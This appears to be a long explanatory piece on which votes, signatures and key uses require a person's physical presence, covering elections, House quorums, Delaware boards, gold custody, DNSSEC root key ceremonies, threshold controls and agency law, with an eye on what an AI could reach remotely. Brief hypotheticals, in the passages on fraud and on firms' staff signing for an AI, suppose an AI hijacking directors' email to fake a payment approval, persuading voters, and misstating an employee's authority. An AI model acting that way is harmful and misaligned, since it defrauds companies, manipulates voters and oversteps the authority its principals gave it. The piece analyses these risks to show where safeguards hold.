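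With postal ballots, as with NIST's posted codes, nobody sees who opens the envelope. An AI that can only communicate would need a person at each address to mark the ballot, sign it and post it. In 2018 a political operative in North Carolina paid workers to collect postal ballots in a congressional race whose apparent winner led by 905 votes. He never had to appear at a polling station, but he needed helpers who could testify against him. Some of them later described what they had done, and the state election board ordered a new election.

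### Proof of citizenship in the United States

Federal law requires people registering to vote to swear, under penalty of perjury, that they are citizens. The SAVE America Act, a Republican bill, would also require a document such as a passport or birth certificate. According to CBS News' *What is the SAVE America Act?*, anyone who registered by post would have to present the document in person. Voters would also need photo identification to cast a ballot, but they could vote by post if they sent a copy, so voting itself would not require a visit.

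The bill has passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate. Senators rejected it on 4 June as an amendment to another bill, according to NPR's *Republicans' sweeping election overhaul fails in the Senate* (2026). Its supporters tried again after the November midterms. The partisan site Freedom Bunker, in *Voter ID Laws Win Big In Midterms Despite Blue Wave* (2026), reported that they still lacked the 60 votes to advance it and that Democrats would control the next Senate.

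President Trump had already tried to require documentary proof of citizenship by executive order in March 2025. A federal judge permanently blocked that requirement on 24 June 2026, ruling that the president has no authority to oversee elections, according to ABC News' *Judge permanently blocks Trump EO requiring proof of citizenship to vote* (2026).

Some states have their own proof-of-citizenship rules. South Dakota, Utah and Wyoming had them in place for the first time in the 2026 midterms, and Arizona already had one for state and local elections. CBS News' *Federal judge blocks enforcement of Ohio proof-of-citizenship requirement for voter registration* reports that a judge suspended Ohio's rule, which applied to people registering at a motor vehicle office. He found that the rule probably conflicted with federal law because it required more than a signed statement. Ohio's secretary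 of state said he would appeal.

Most of this argument concerns documents, which a voter could in principle copy and send. But South Dakota's state guidance requires people with certain types of identification to register in person. A lawsuit asks the court to make the state withdraw that guidance and accept photocopies.

Requiring a visit would make it harder to register invented people from a computer, but the bill's supporters say they want to stop noncitizens from voting, which NPR reports has never happened in more than microscopic numbers. The requirement could affect far more citizens. A 2024 study led by the Brennan Center for Justice, which opposes the bill, estimated that 21.3 million citizens of voting age lack ready access to proof of citizenship, as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. federal judge bars Trump's requirement for citizenship proof to vote* (2026).

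### Disputes over postal ballots

In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that states may count postal ballots that voters cast by Election Day but that arrive later, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court says states can count mail ballots that arrive after* (2026).

Another dispute, over mail ballots, is still before the courts. In August 2026 the Postal Service, acting on an executive order, issued a rule that would require states to give it lists of voters' names and addresses before it would deliver their ballots. Judges blocked the rule for the midterms. An appeals court noted that the government had produced no evidence of past fraud to justify the rule, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court hands Trump a loss on mail voting* (2026).

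A judge in Washington has also blocked the rule for later federal elections, including the one in 2028. *GOP state officials push to revive Trump's mail voting restrictions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the Trump administration decided not to appeal, but twelve Republican state attorneys general appealed on 12 November. Even if they win, the rule would not require anyone to vote in person, though it would make voting by post somewhat harder by putting postal voters' names on a list that the federal government holds.

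### Sending a ballot over the internet

Now that Maria lives in Manchester, she counts as an overseas voter in American elections. Federal law requires states to offer military and overseas voters a blank ballot electronically. The state where she last lived determines whether she can return the marked ballot the same way. Roughly thirty states let at least some of these voters return it by fax, by email or through a website. They often ask the voter to give up her right to a secret ballot, because an official may see her name and her choices together.

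In 2020 four federal agencies, including NIST, rated returning ballots electronically as high-risk even with security controls. A flaw in an online system could let an attacker change many ballots at once, whereas a thief who intercepts postal ballots has to alter them one at a time.

Estonia offers internet voting to all voters. In the local elections of October 2025, voters cast 270,818 of 594,117 votes (45.6%) online, according to the official results page, Valimised.ee's *Local elections 2025* (2025). The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, puts the share at 45.8%, using a slightly lower total, and at 46.9% for the previous local elections in 2021. Internet voting is well established in Estonia, but it isn't steadily replacing paper.

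An Estonian voter downloads a program and identifies herself with PIN codes and a state identity card or its mobile phone equivalent. The program encrypts her choice and adds her digital signature. Election officials remove the signature before they decrypt the vote, much as American officials separate a postal ballot from its envelope. She can vote again online, and only her last vote counts. She can also replace her online vote with a paper ballot until the polls close, according to *Election Week* (2025), a guide from the Estonian Centre Party (Keskerakond). These rules let her change a vote that she cast with someone standing over her.

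#### Secrecy makes fraud hard to detect

Critics of internet voting worry that software could change a vote without anyone knowing. If a thief takes money from Anna's bank account, she sees it on her statement and the bank can look up the transaction. An election office must not know how she voted, so it can't send her a record of her vote. If malware on her laptop showed her one candidate and submitted a vote for another, the stored vote would look normal.

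Secrecy also makes mistakes hard to undo. In October 2026 the US Justice Department asked California to set aside the postal ballots of more than 20,000 voters it suspected were noncitizens, but the courts rejected the request. State officials said they separate ballots from their envelopes during processing, so the disputed ones could be hard to find, according to Mundo Now's *Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Block 20,000 California Mail-In Ballots* (2026).

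#### What voter verification can catch

In Estonia, a voter who has voted on a computer can scan a code with her phone to see which candidate the server has recorded. Malware on the computer can't easily control what the phone shows. The check works only for a limited time, and it gives a vote buyer no firm proof because she can vote again later.

Nearly 10% of internet voters used this check in the 2024 European Parliament election, according to *I-voting* (2025), by Estonia's state information system authority, RIA. The check can expose tampering even when few voters use it. If malware alters votes at random and one voter in ten checks, the chance that nobody checks any of *n* altered votes is 0.9 to the power *n*. That is about 0.5% for 50 altered votes and about 35% for ten. Verification therefore protects a national result better than a close race for a village council, which a few altered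 votes could decide.

The calculation assumes that voters who see the wrong name report it, that officials believe them, and that the attacker can't predict who will check. An attacker might do better by replacing the vote after the voter has checked it. In a laboratory test published in 2014, researchers led by Alex Halderman built malware that did this by recording the voter's PIN and casting a new vote if she left her card in the reader.

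*Local Elections in Estonia* (2025) reports that Council of Europe observers found the October election, including online voting, well organised and transparent. Their judgement is useful evidence about procedures, but they couldn't tell whether thousands of private laptops were free of malware.

### Quorums and proxies in the US House

A legislature usually needs a minimum number of members, called a *quorum*, to be present before it can act. The US Constitution sets the quorum at a majority of each chamber and allows those present to compel absent members to attend.

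House members ordinarily can't let anyone else vote for them. Because they vote with electronic cards, the rule depends partly on trust. In February 2025 critics accused one representative of letting a colleague vote for him while he taped a television show in California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fifth Circuit grills DOJ on legality of House's pandemic-era proxy voting policy*.

The House allowed members to vote by proxy from May 2020 until the end of 2022 because of the pandemic. An absent member sent a signed letter naming a colleague, who could represent up to ten members and had to follow each one's exact instructions. The House published the names, so a member could easily find out if a proxy had disobeyed. In 2021 and 2022, members cast 49,470 proxy votes in 987 roll calls, or about 50 per roll call, according to a House report quoted in The Blaze's *Democrat-run Congress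 violated Constitution with $1.7 trillion spending bill in 2022* (2026).

The House also counted absent members towards the quorum if they had a proxy. On 23 December 2022 it passed a $1.7 trillion spending bill by 225 votes to 201. The Fifth Circuit's *State of Texas v. Blanche* (2026) records that 226 of the 427 participating members did so by proxy. The 201 who took part in person were fewer than the 216 needed for a majority of the 431 sitting members.

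Texas sued to avoid following the part of the new law that makes employers accommodate pregnant workers. A district court agreed with Texas in 2024. In August 2025 a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed the decision. The panel held that a quorum does not require physical presence.

The full court set aside the panel's ruling in January 2026 and reached the opposite result on 20 November, by nine votes to eight. The majority reasoned that a power to compel "absent Members" to attend implies that they don't count toward a quorum while they are away, and that Congress had followed this reading for more than 230 years. The main dissent replied that the Constitution lets each chamber decide how to establish a quorum, and pointed out that since 1789 Congress has often acted by unanimous consent without a majority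 on the floor.

The decision is narrow. According to the National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Holds PWFA Was Unconstitutionally Enacted* (2026), the court did not decide whether members could join by video, whether proxy votes are lawful when enough other members are present, or even whether members must be in their seats. It blocked only the pregnancy provisions, and only against Texas as an employer. Everyone else must still obey the law, even though the court said Congress did not validly pass it. The government can ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling.

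In 2025 a bipartisan group of House members tried to force a vote on another exception to the attendance rule, which would have let new parents vote remotely. House leaders agreed to *vote pairing* instead, in which a member who is present and disagrees with the absent parent gives up their vote, so the two cancel out. The British House of Commons lets MPs on parental leave appoint another MP as a proxy.

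### Shareholders

Shareholders have far more freedom to have others vote for them. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, a shareholder can authorise a proxy electronically. Shares represented by proxy count towards the quorum, which is normally a majority of the voting shares. The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar arrangement in the US House of Representatives.

Companies can have looser voting rules because a shareholder's vote is a property right. Votes usually come with shares, so someone can lawfully get more votes by buying more shares. A shareholder also does not have to be human, and many are funds or other companies.

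Under Delaware law, the board may hold the annual meeting entirely online. The company must take reasonable steps to verify that the people voting are shareholders or their proxies, but the law does not require it to see them. Shareholders can also act without a meeting if the owners of enough shares consent in writing, although many public companies' charters forbid this.

An AI can't own shares because it lacks legal capacity. But if a company owns shares and lets an AI assistant decide how to vote them, the company can submit those votes without anyone travelling.

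### Directors

Delaware has stricter rules on who can vote as a director, but its rules on where they vote from are just as loose. Each director of a corporation must be a natural person, so neither an AI nor another company can hold the post. A director can't send a proxy, because the shareholders chose her for her own judgement. Some lawyers think other types of company can operate with no human members.

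A director can join a board meeting by telephone or video as long as everyone can hear one another, and the law treats her as present in person. The directors can also act without a meeting if all of them consent in writing, which includes email.

Suppose Anna's company has five directors. They can make a decision by email only if all five agree, so one director who objects or fails to reply can stop it. But at a meeting, under Delaware's default rules, three directors make a quorum and two of those three can carry a vote. If Anna is the only director, she can act for the whole board by sending one email.

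Directors can legally take advice from an AI, but they have a duty to inform themselves, and shareholders can sue directors who approve proposals without examining them. Even so, a lazy board could let an AI make most of the company's decisions for years before anyone sued.

### The four questions for each kind of vote

| | Public election | US House | Delaware shareholders | Delaware directors |
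|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose body must be there? | The voter's at a polling station; nobody's for a postal or internet vote | A majority of members, for a quorum | Nobody's | Nobody's, but every director must be human |
| Will video do? | No, though some places accept votes by post or internet | Not under current House rules; the Fifth Circuit left the constitutional question open | Yes, if the board holds the meeting online | Yes, and so will a telephone |
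| May another person stand in? | Generally no; Britain allows limited proxy voting | Not under current House rules | Yes | No |
| What follows if someone breaks the rule? | Officials may reject the ballot; a court or election board may order a new election if enough votes are in doubt | A court may refuse to enforce the law against whoever sued | A court may set the vote aside | The decision may be invalid, though the company can often ratify it later |

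### How many people a wrongdoer needs

Stealing 10,000 postal votes requires handling ballots sent to thousands of addresses and producing thousands of plausible signatures. The thief would need helpers, and North Carolina's election board learned of one such scheme partly because helpers talked. Internet voting could remove these obstacles, so a flaw in a voting program is much more serious than the theft of a single postal ballot.

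Faking a board decision takes far fewer acts than stealing an election. An AI that broke into five directors' email accounts could send five messages approving a payment. The approval would have no legal effect because the directors never agreed, but the bank might release the money before anyone found out. The fraud would be easier to prove than a stolen election, because board votes are recorded by name and any director can say that she didn't send the email. Members of Congress can disown a false vote in the same way, whereas an ordinary voter may never learn that her vote was changed.

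An AI could also influence an election by writing to voters or telephoning them, and researchers have begun to measure how persuasive such systems are. Any voters the AI persuaded could then go to the polling station, show their own identification and cast valid votes.

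## Keeping keys and valuables in a physical place

Nobody can remove a gold bar from a vault remotely, but its owner can sell it remotely, because ownership changes in the vault's records while the bar stays in place. A vault therefore offers less protection against someone who can only communicate if that person wants the gold's value rather than the metal itself. Secret keys locked in hardware have a similar weakness, since an impostor doesn't need to steal a key if he can get the key holders to use it for him.

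### Owning, holding and giving orders

Suppose Ben keeps a gold bar in a commercial vault and lets his financial adviser tell the vault company when to release or transfer it. Ben owns the bar and the company holds it. The adviser can have it moved, although he has never touched it and has no right to keep it.

A burglar who steals the bar from the vault doesn't become its owner, and a court would make him give it back. Impersonating the adviser is easier than breaking in, because the company's own staff will move the bar for the impersonator.

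Two rival boards of Venezuela's central bank each claimed the right to instruct the Bank of England about gold held in London, although both accepted that the Venezuelan bank owned it. In December 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that English courts had to accept the British government's recognition of Juan Guaidó, who had appointed one of the boards, as president. The rival government controlled the Venezuelan bank's building in Caracas, but that did not give it access to the gold.

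### Gold that changes owner without moving

The Bank of England looks after more than 400,000 gold bars in nine underground vaults for the British government, other governments and banks. When one customer sells gold to another, the Bank usually leaves the bars where they are and records the new owner in its system. The Bank gives this as a reason for central banks to store gold in London, where they can easily find buyers.

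*The Bank's Golden Evolution*, published by the LBMA, the London gold market's trade association, explains that each customer owns specific bars. An older LBMA article, *As Safe as the Bank of England*, describes a computer system that tracks the owner and exact location of every bar. Most other gold accounts in London are *unallocated*. The Bank of England's *The role of the BoE in the gold market* explains that a customer with an unallocated account has a claim on a commercial bank for a certain amount of gold, but no title to particular bars. If that bank failed, the customer would probably have to wait to be paid along with the bank's other creditors.

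Changing a record cannot move a gold bar from London to New York. In early 2025, traders rushed to send gold to the United States because they feared tariffs. *Bank of England's gold diggers grapple with Trump-fueled frenzy* reports that traders could start a trade with a click, but people then had to move the bars. The Bank's vault staff were busier than they had been in years, and refineries had months of orders to recast London bars into a form the US futures market accepts.

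Owners can avoid most of the transport by selling in one city and buying in another. Between March and August 2026 the Dutch central bank moved about 86 tonnes of gold from North America to London. According to VietNamNet's *Làn sóng vàng 'hồi hương'*, it sold 59 tonnes in New York and bought the same amount in London, so it had to ship only 27 tonnes. France sold the last 129 tonnes it held in New York in 26 transactions, bought replacements in Europe and now keeps all its gold in Paris.

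The Dutch central bank attributed its move to "geopolitical unrest" but insisted that it had excellent relations with the central banks that had been holding the gold (Thiffault, 2026, *DNB moves North America-held gold, citing ‘geopolitical unrest’*). It also said that gold in London would be easier to trade in a crisis. France denied any political motive. *Europe sent its gold to the U.S. for safe keeping* (Ma, 2026) reports that central banks increasingly weigh the risk of relying on a custodian against physical access and ease of sale.

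Ash (2026) writes in *Foreign Gold in New York Fed Hits 7-Decade Low* that many countries have kept newly bought gold at home since the United States and the European Union froze Russian assets in 2022. Ash works for a bullion dealer, which profits when people worry about asset freezes, but the 2022 freeze showed that a custodian's government can stop it from following the owner's orders. A gold bar's location therefore still matters, because it determines which government can block those orders.

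### Shares without certificates

Selling shares used to involve delivering a paper certificate. In the late 1960s American brokers fell so far behind on this paperwork that the New York Stock Exchange closed on Wednesdays for part of 1968 to let them catch up. The industry set up the Depository Trust Company in 1973 to hold the certificates in one place and record trades as changes to accounts. An institution that does this is a *central securities depository*. Keeping certificates in its vault is called *immobilisation*, and doing without certificates is called *dematerialisation*.

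If Anna buys shares in a large American company through a broker, the company's register will normally list the shareholder as Cede & Co., the nominee of a central depository. The depository's records list her broker, and the broker's records list Anna. She benefits from the shares and can order the broker to sell them, but neither she nor the broker holds a paper certificate.

Under the European Union's 2014 regulation on central securities depositories, EU issuers whose securities trade on European venues had to use book entry for new issues from 1 January 2023 and for all their traded securities from 1 January 2025. They can comply by dematerialising the securities or by immobilising them, so a certificate may still be held in a depository's vault.

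Many small investors in the United Kingdom still have paper share certificates. In July 2025 a government taskforce led by Douglas Flint recommended ending these certificates and moving the holdings to digital registers. The government accepted the recommendations and aims to complete this first step by the end of 2027.

To steal an investor's certificated shares, a thief must forge a transfer form and either obtain the certificate or persuade the company's registrar to replace it. If the shares are held in book-entry form, the thief needs the investor's login or a convincing instruction to the broker. Both kinds of theft leave records, but only stealing the certificate requires someone to enter the investor's house.

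#### Electronic trade documents

A *bill of lading* is a document that a shipping company issues for a cargo. Traders can sell the cargo while it is at sea by passing on the document, because whoever lawfully holds it can claim the goods at the port. English law used to require a paper bill because an electronic file could not legally be possessed.

The Electronic Trade Documents Act, in force since September 2023, lets people possess an electronic bill of lading in the same way as a paper one. The document must be on a reliable system that distinguishes it from copies and prevents more than one person from controlling it at a time, unless they act jointly. A holder who transfers the document must lose control of it.

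A sheet of paper meets these conditions without any special system because it can be in only one place. Parliament allowed software to provide the same exclusivity, so a trader can now transfer a shipload of coffee without handing over anything physical, although someone still has to go to the port to unload it.

### A secret key that nobody can carry away

A cryptographic key is a very large number, so a thief can copy it without taking the original. Organisations therefore keep their most valuable keys in *hardware security modules*, devices that use a key internally without revealing it. Many of these devices erase the key if someone tries to open them.

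One of the best-documented examples protects the domain name system, which converts names such as a bank's web address into the numbers computers use to find each other. An attacker who gave false answers could send the bank's customers to the wrong server. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the answers so that computers can detect false ones.

The signatures form a chain that starts at the *root key signing key* (here, the root key). The root key signs the *zone signing key*, which Verisign, an American company, uses to sign the list at the top of the naming system. Software around the world already has the public half of the root key and can check the chain from there.

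ICANN, a non-profit in California, manages the root key through its IANA department. The key is less powerful than its nickname, "the key to the internet", suggests. *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, points out that the key does not directly protect encrypted connections between browsers and websites.

### The root key ceremony

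People normally gather to use the root key four times a year, alternating between secure sites in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Each site has a locked ceremony room, with two safes in a cage inside it. One safe holds the security modules and the other the smartcards that activate them. Nobody may be in the room or the cage without another authorised person.

Each site has seven *crypto officers*, members of the internet's technical community who do not work for ICANN or Verisign. Each officer keeps a metal key to a deposit box in the second safe. Three officers are enough to activate a module, but IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* says staff try to have at least four attend in case one cannot take part.

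The simplest type of ceremony, as APNIC describes it, goes like this:

1. A staff member opens the smartcard safe. Each officer unlocks a deposit box, which takes both the officer's key and one that the ceremony administrator brings. They check that the smartcard's tamper-evident bag is intact and that its serial number matches the record of the last ceremony.

2. A different staff member opens the equipment safe. The administrator takes out a security module, a disc with the software and a laptop that has no hard drive, battery or wireless connection.

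3. The administrator sets up the equipment on a table, checks the software and connects the laptop to the module. The laptop never connects to a network.

4. Three officers hand over their smartcards, and the administrator inserts them one at a time to activate the module.

5. The laptop displays a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the zone signing key that Verisign wants signed. A Verisign representative reads the fingerprint aloud from the company's own documents. If everyone agrees that the two match, the administrator types "y" and the module produces the signatures.

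6. The officers' smartcards deactivate the module. Staff seal the equipment in new bags and return it to the safes, and everyone signs the script to confirm that it is an accurate record.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires at least nine people for an ordinary signing: an administrator, two internal witnesses, two people who open the safes, three crypto officers and a system administrator. The two who open the safes hold different combinations, and neither may enter the cage without an escort.

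ICANN broadcasts each ceremony live. For the ceremony on 12 November 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* provides the footage from three audit cameras, the annotated script and the computer logs. Most people will never look at these records, but an expert who suspected misuse could examine them.

The resulting signatures usually cover three months. IANA divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days, and the module signs a set of keys for each slot in advance. Verisign can then sign the daily changes to the root list without anyone returning to the vault. As with Maria's passport, people appear in person at the start and the rest happens remotely.

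### The key change of October 2026

On 11 October 2026 the root zone switched to a new root key, for the second time since signing began in 2010. JPRS, the registry for Japanese domain names, reports in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that ICANN announced four days later that the switch had gone as planned. ICANN was still looking into reports that some systems were affected.

The crypto officers did not have to gather that day, because the August ceremony had already produced the signatures for the last quarter of the year. Staff had generated the new key in April 2024. It appeared in the root zone from January 2025 so that software had time to start trusting it. ICANN (2026) warned that systems trusting only the old key might be unable to look up names after the change.

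*The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reports that staff generated an earlier replacement key in 2023 but abandoned it because the manufacturer had stopped supporting the security modules. The first key change was a year late because data in 2017 suggested that some systems might not be ready.

IANA staff can still reverse the latest change, because the procedure allows them to postpone or reverse each step until they revoke the old key. The November ceremony produced signatures for both going ahead and backing out. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* schedules the revocation for 11 January 2027. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules the deletion of the old key for 29 April and the generation of its successor for the following day.

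### When the key holders could not travel

A crypto officer writes in LACNIC's *A Theatrical Plot and a Secret Key* that the security module "cannot work without us". This is true in a normal ceremony, but ICANN can manage without the officers in an emergency.

In April 2020 the pandemic prevented many of the people with trusted roles in ICANN's root key ceremonies from travelling. If nobody had used the root key by July, its signatures would have expired and software that checks them would have rejected DNS answers. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) explains that ICANN spreads these roles among people in different places to reduce the risk of collusion, but also designed both sites so that staff could hold a ceremony on their own after a disaster.

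The plan was to use the officers' smartcards without the officers present, either by borrowing their keys or by drilling open their boxes. On a mailing list, Myasoedov (2020) objected that this would "shatter confidence" in the system of community representatives. ICANN's board acknowledged that it might reduce trust, but thought the alternative was much worse.

Four officers sent their keys to separate staff members in tamper-evident bags, according to The Register (2020). ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says only seven people would be in the secure facility. The officers watched by video as staff opened the bags, and each gave permission to use their key. To avoid meeting again that year, the group produced nine months of signatures instead of three. The next ceremony, in February 2021, worked the same way.

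Even in normal times, an officer who refuses to come cannot block a ceremony alone. Under IANA's procedure, staff must force open a deposit box in front of a witness if its key is unavailable. IANA's *KSK Key Management Procedure v3.7* (2024) normally requires two keys to open a box. Staff also had to have a safe drilled in February 2020, when its lock failed and a locksmith needed almost 20 hours to get in.

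The officers' metal keys therefore add little physical security. Their main benefit is that they make it hard for ICANN's staff to misuse the root key secretly, because the staff would have to explain to seven outsiders why a ceremony had taken place without them. APNIC similarly notes that a dishonest officer would have hardly any more access than a passer-by, because a deposit box key is useless outside the cage.

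### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The US Defense Department applies a similar principle to nuclear weapons. Its *two-person rule* requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon or certain of its components. Each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task, so a guard who knows nothing about the weapon could not be the second person.

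Minuteman missile crews follow the same principle. In an underground launch centre, two officers have to turn their switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

The two officers check that a launch order is genuine and then carry it out. The rule does not require them to agree that the launch is wise. The Congressional Research Service explains that the president alone has the authority to order the use of American nuclear weapons. Requiring two officers protects well against one who acts without orders, but much less against a false order that passes both officers' checks.

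### How much a threshold helps

A *threshold control* requires at least *m* of *n* key holders to take part before anyone can use a key. At each root key site, at least three of the seven crypto officers must take part.

Suppose an impostor asks all the holders to approve something they should refuse. Each wrongly agrees with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that exactly *k* of them agree is

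C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. The impostor succeeds if *k* is at least *m*, so his chance of success is the sum of this expression for every *k* from *m* to *n*.

If there are seven holders and *p* is 0.1, the chance that none wrongly agrees is 47.8%, that exactly one does is 37.2%, and that exactly two do is 12.4%. That leaves a chance of about 2.6% that three or more do. A sole holder would wrongly agree 10% of the time, so requiring three to agree removes about three-quarters of the risk.

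A high threshold can also block legitimate access, because honest holders may be ill or unable to travel. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that each holder is unavailable with probability 0.1, again independently.

| Holders required, out of seven | Chance that enough wrongly agree | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | Below 0.001% |
| 2 | 15% | Below 0.001% |
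| 3 | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 7 | Below 0.001% | 52% |

A threshold of two is worse than a sole holder, because the impostor can try seven people and needs only two. Requiring all seven would make misuse very unlikely but prevent legitimate use about half the time. Three is a reasonable compromise, although the 10% figures are only illustrative. The calculation also leaves out the chance that someone the impostor approaches will report him.

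The most fragile assumption is that the holders err independently. If they all rely on the same screen, email account or manager, one false instruction may mislead them all. If each holder still errs 10% of the time, but half of those errors come from a deception that fools all seven, the chance that at least three agree rises from 2.6% to 5.4%. If every error comes from a shared deception, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single holder.

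A larger group does not solve this problem. The holders need separate ways to find out what they are approving.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit had kept the money in a *cold wallet*, whose keys stay offline except when someone needs to approve a transaction. Several people had to approve each transfer.

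The approvers took part as the rules required. They believed they were authorising a routine transfer, because the thieves had tampered with the software that displayed it, but their approval gave the thieves control of the wallet. No approver had to be dishonest or lose a key, and the public accounts of the theft describe no step that required a thief to be near a key.

This was close to the worst case in the calculation, since the approvers all relied on the same display and were all misled. One theft isn't enough to estimate how often such attacks succeed, but it shows that a threshold can fail without the holders conspiring or making separate mistakes. The theft also took considerable hacking skill, and a persuasive email alone would probably not have been enough.

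The root key ceremony guards against this kind of deception in its fifth step. The crypto officers don't have to trust the laptop's description of what they are signing, because a Verisign representative reads out the fingerprint from a separate record. IANA's procedure also allows the participants to do this check over a loudspeaker phone with someone they know. The separate record adds more protection than the representative's physical presence. But if someone had replaced the key in Verisign's systems before the company made its record, the fingerprints would match and the participants would approve the wrong key.

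### What the four questions show about keys and vaults

| | Gold at the Bank of England | Root key | Bybit-style wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose body must be there? | Nobody's to change the owner; vault staff to move the bars | At least nine people in a normal ceremony, including three crypto officers | Each approver's, wherever that approver's key is |
| Will video do? | Nobody needs to appear for a change of owner | Not normally; the crypto officers took part by video in 2020 and 2021 | The approvers do not have to meet |
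| May another person stand in? | Yes, if the owner authorises them | Other crypto officers can; in an emergency, staff can use the officers' smartcards | The system accepts anyone who has the key |
| What follows if someone breaks the rule? | The owner can ask the Bank or a court to restore its title | The signature still works until ICANN replaces the key | The transfer still takes effect, and nobody can normally reverse it |

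The two-person rule is stricter than any of these. The second person has to be beside the weapon, and only someone with the right authorisation and training can take over.

An English will is void if a witness is missing, even if it looks perfect, but a signature from the root key would still work if staff had broken the rules to produce it. Every computer that checked the signature would accept it, even if staff had made it at night with stolen smartcards, because the computers check only the mathematics. Investigators could use the footage and logs to prove the misuse, but ICANN would still have to get a new key to systems all over the world.

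Bybit kept its legal claim to the stolen money, but whoever controlled the money could move it on the network. The Bank of England could more easily undo a fraudulent transfer of gold. If a thief tricked the Bank into changing the recorded owner on a Friday, the bars would probably still be in the vault on Monday, and the Bank could refuse to release them while a court decided who owned them.

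## When the law lets one person act for another

Ben's financial adviser can tell a vault company to move Ben's gold because Ben has authorised him to. The law of agency sets out when one person's act counts as another's. Ben is the principal and the adviser is his legal agent. If the adviser sells the gold within his authority, the buyer has a contract with Ben, and the adviser normally has no rights or duties under it.

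When the law lets an agent act for someone, that person may not have to travel, but someone still does. If Anna may send her brother to sign a deed, an AI working for her needs to arrange his visit instead of hers.

### Actual and apparent authority

*Actual authority* comes from the principal's dealings with the legal agent. It can be express or implied, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains. Ben gives express authority when he tells his adviser to sell the gold. The adviser probably also has implied authority to pay the dealer's usual fee, because that is a normal part of selling gold.

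*Apparent authority*, also called ostensible authority, protects the other party to the deal. It arises when the principal's words or conduct lead someone to believe that the legal agent has authority, and that person reasonably relies on that belief. Suppose Ben tells a dealer that the adviser handles all his gold, but privately forbids any sale above $10,000. If the adviser sells the dealer a $50,000 bar, the sale binds Ben unless the dealer knew or should have known about the limit. Ben can claim compensation from the adviser for disobeying him.

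An impostor who merely says he works for Ben has neither kind of authority, because the dealer's belief must come from something Ben said or did. Ben can still adopt the sale afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. If Ben doesn't, the dealer can pursue only the impostor.

### Powers of attorney

A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the principal, authorizes another, the legal agent or attorney, to act for them. The attorney need not be a lawyer. For example, Anna could appoint her brother Carl to sell her house while she is abroad. He could negotiate the price, sign the deed and appear before a notary for her, as long as the document covers those acts.

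Ben could appoint his adviser over the telephone, but authority to sign a deed generally has to be given by deed. In England every power of attorney must be a deed, so Anna needs a witness with her when she signs it. Some American states require a notary, and banks and land registries often expect one even where the law does not require it. Anna therefore has to meet a presence requirement once, and Carl can then sign for her for years.

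An ordinary English power ends if Anna loses the mental capacity to manage her affairs, but a *lasting power of attorney* continues. It requires more safeguards because Anna may no longer be able to supervise Carl. An independent person must certify that she understands the document and that nobody is pressuring her. Carl must sign it too, and a public office must register it before he can use it. In the United States, many states have adopted a model law under which a power continues after the principal loses capacity unless the document provides otherwise. The model law also requires express permission before an attorney can make gifts or change who receives the principal's life insurance.

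Carl can delegate routine tasks, but he normally needs Anna's permission to let somebody else make his decisions. If he lets an AI choose the buyer and the price, he may breach his duty to Anna. The buyer still receives a valid deed, because Carl had authority to sign it.

Anna could not appoint the AI instead of Carl, because an attorney must be a legal person. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of its user. Under that approach, a program can be neither a principal nor a legal agent.

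### Acts that nobody else can perform

Some acts are non-delegable, although the law may let other people help or make narrow exceptions.

| Act | Why the named person must perform it | What others may do |
|---|---|---|
| Voting in a public election | To stop people from buying votes or forcing others to hand them over | Help a disabled voter mark the ballot; in Britain, act as a proxy within strict limits |
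| Testifying | The court wants the witness's own knowledge, given on penalty of perjury | Interpret, or ask questions |
| Marrying | Each partner must consent freely | Stand in at the ceremony in a few American states, mainly for members of the armed forces |
| Making a will | The testator will be dead when the will takes effect and cannot correct a substitute's choices | Sign at the testator's direction and in the testator's presence; an English court can make a will for someone who lacks capacity |
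| Voting as a Delaware director | The shareholders chose that director for her own judgement | Advise her |
| Standing trial for a felony | The defendant must be able to answer the case and face the punishment | Speak for the defendant, as her lawyer |

Acts that can't be delegated are much harder to obtain in bulk. One employee can sign a thousand contracts for a company, but an AI would generally need a thousand voters to get a thousand votes. The rules don't require people to think for themselves, however, so a vote is valid even if the voter asked a chatbot whom to support and copied its answer onto her ballot.

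### When a firm's staff sign for an AI

Software cannot be a principal, so a human or a company must be the party to each formal act. In the simplest case, that party is a firm using an AI for its own business.

Suppose Anna's company uses an AI to choose suppliers, negotiate prices and draft contracts, which an employee called Dina signs. If Dina has authority to sign them, the contracts bind the company even though the AI chose the terms, and usually even if Dina didn't read them.

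The law is less clear if the AI emails a supplier to say that Dina can sign a contract when she can't. The company is responsible for the supplier's mistake if the email counts as the company's own statement. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held an airline responsible for misinformation from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was effectively a separate legal entity, as Blycha and colleagues note. The case did not concern authority to sign, and it doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that Anna's company would struggle to deny responsibility for the email. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether a digital credential that overstates an AI's permissions could bind the company behind it.

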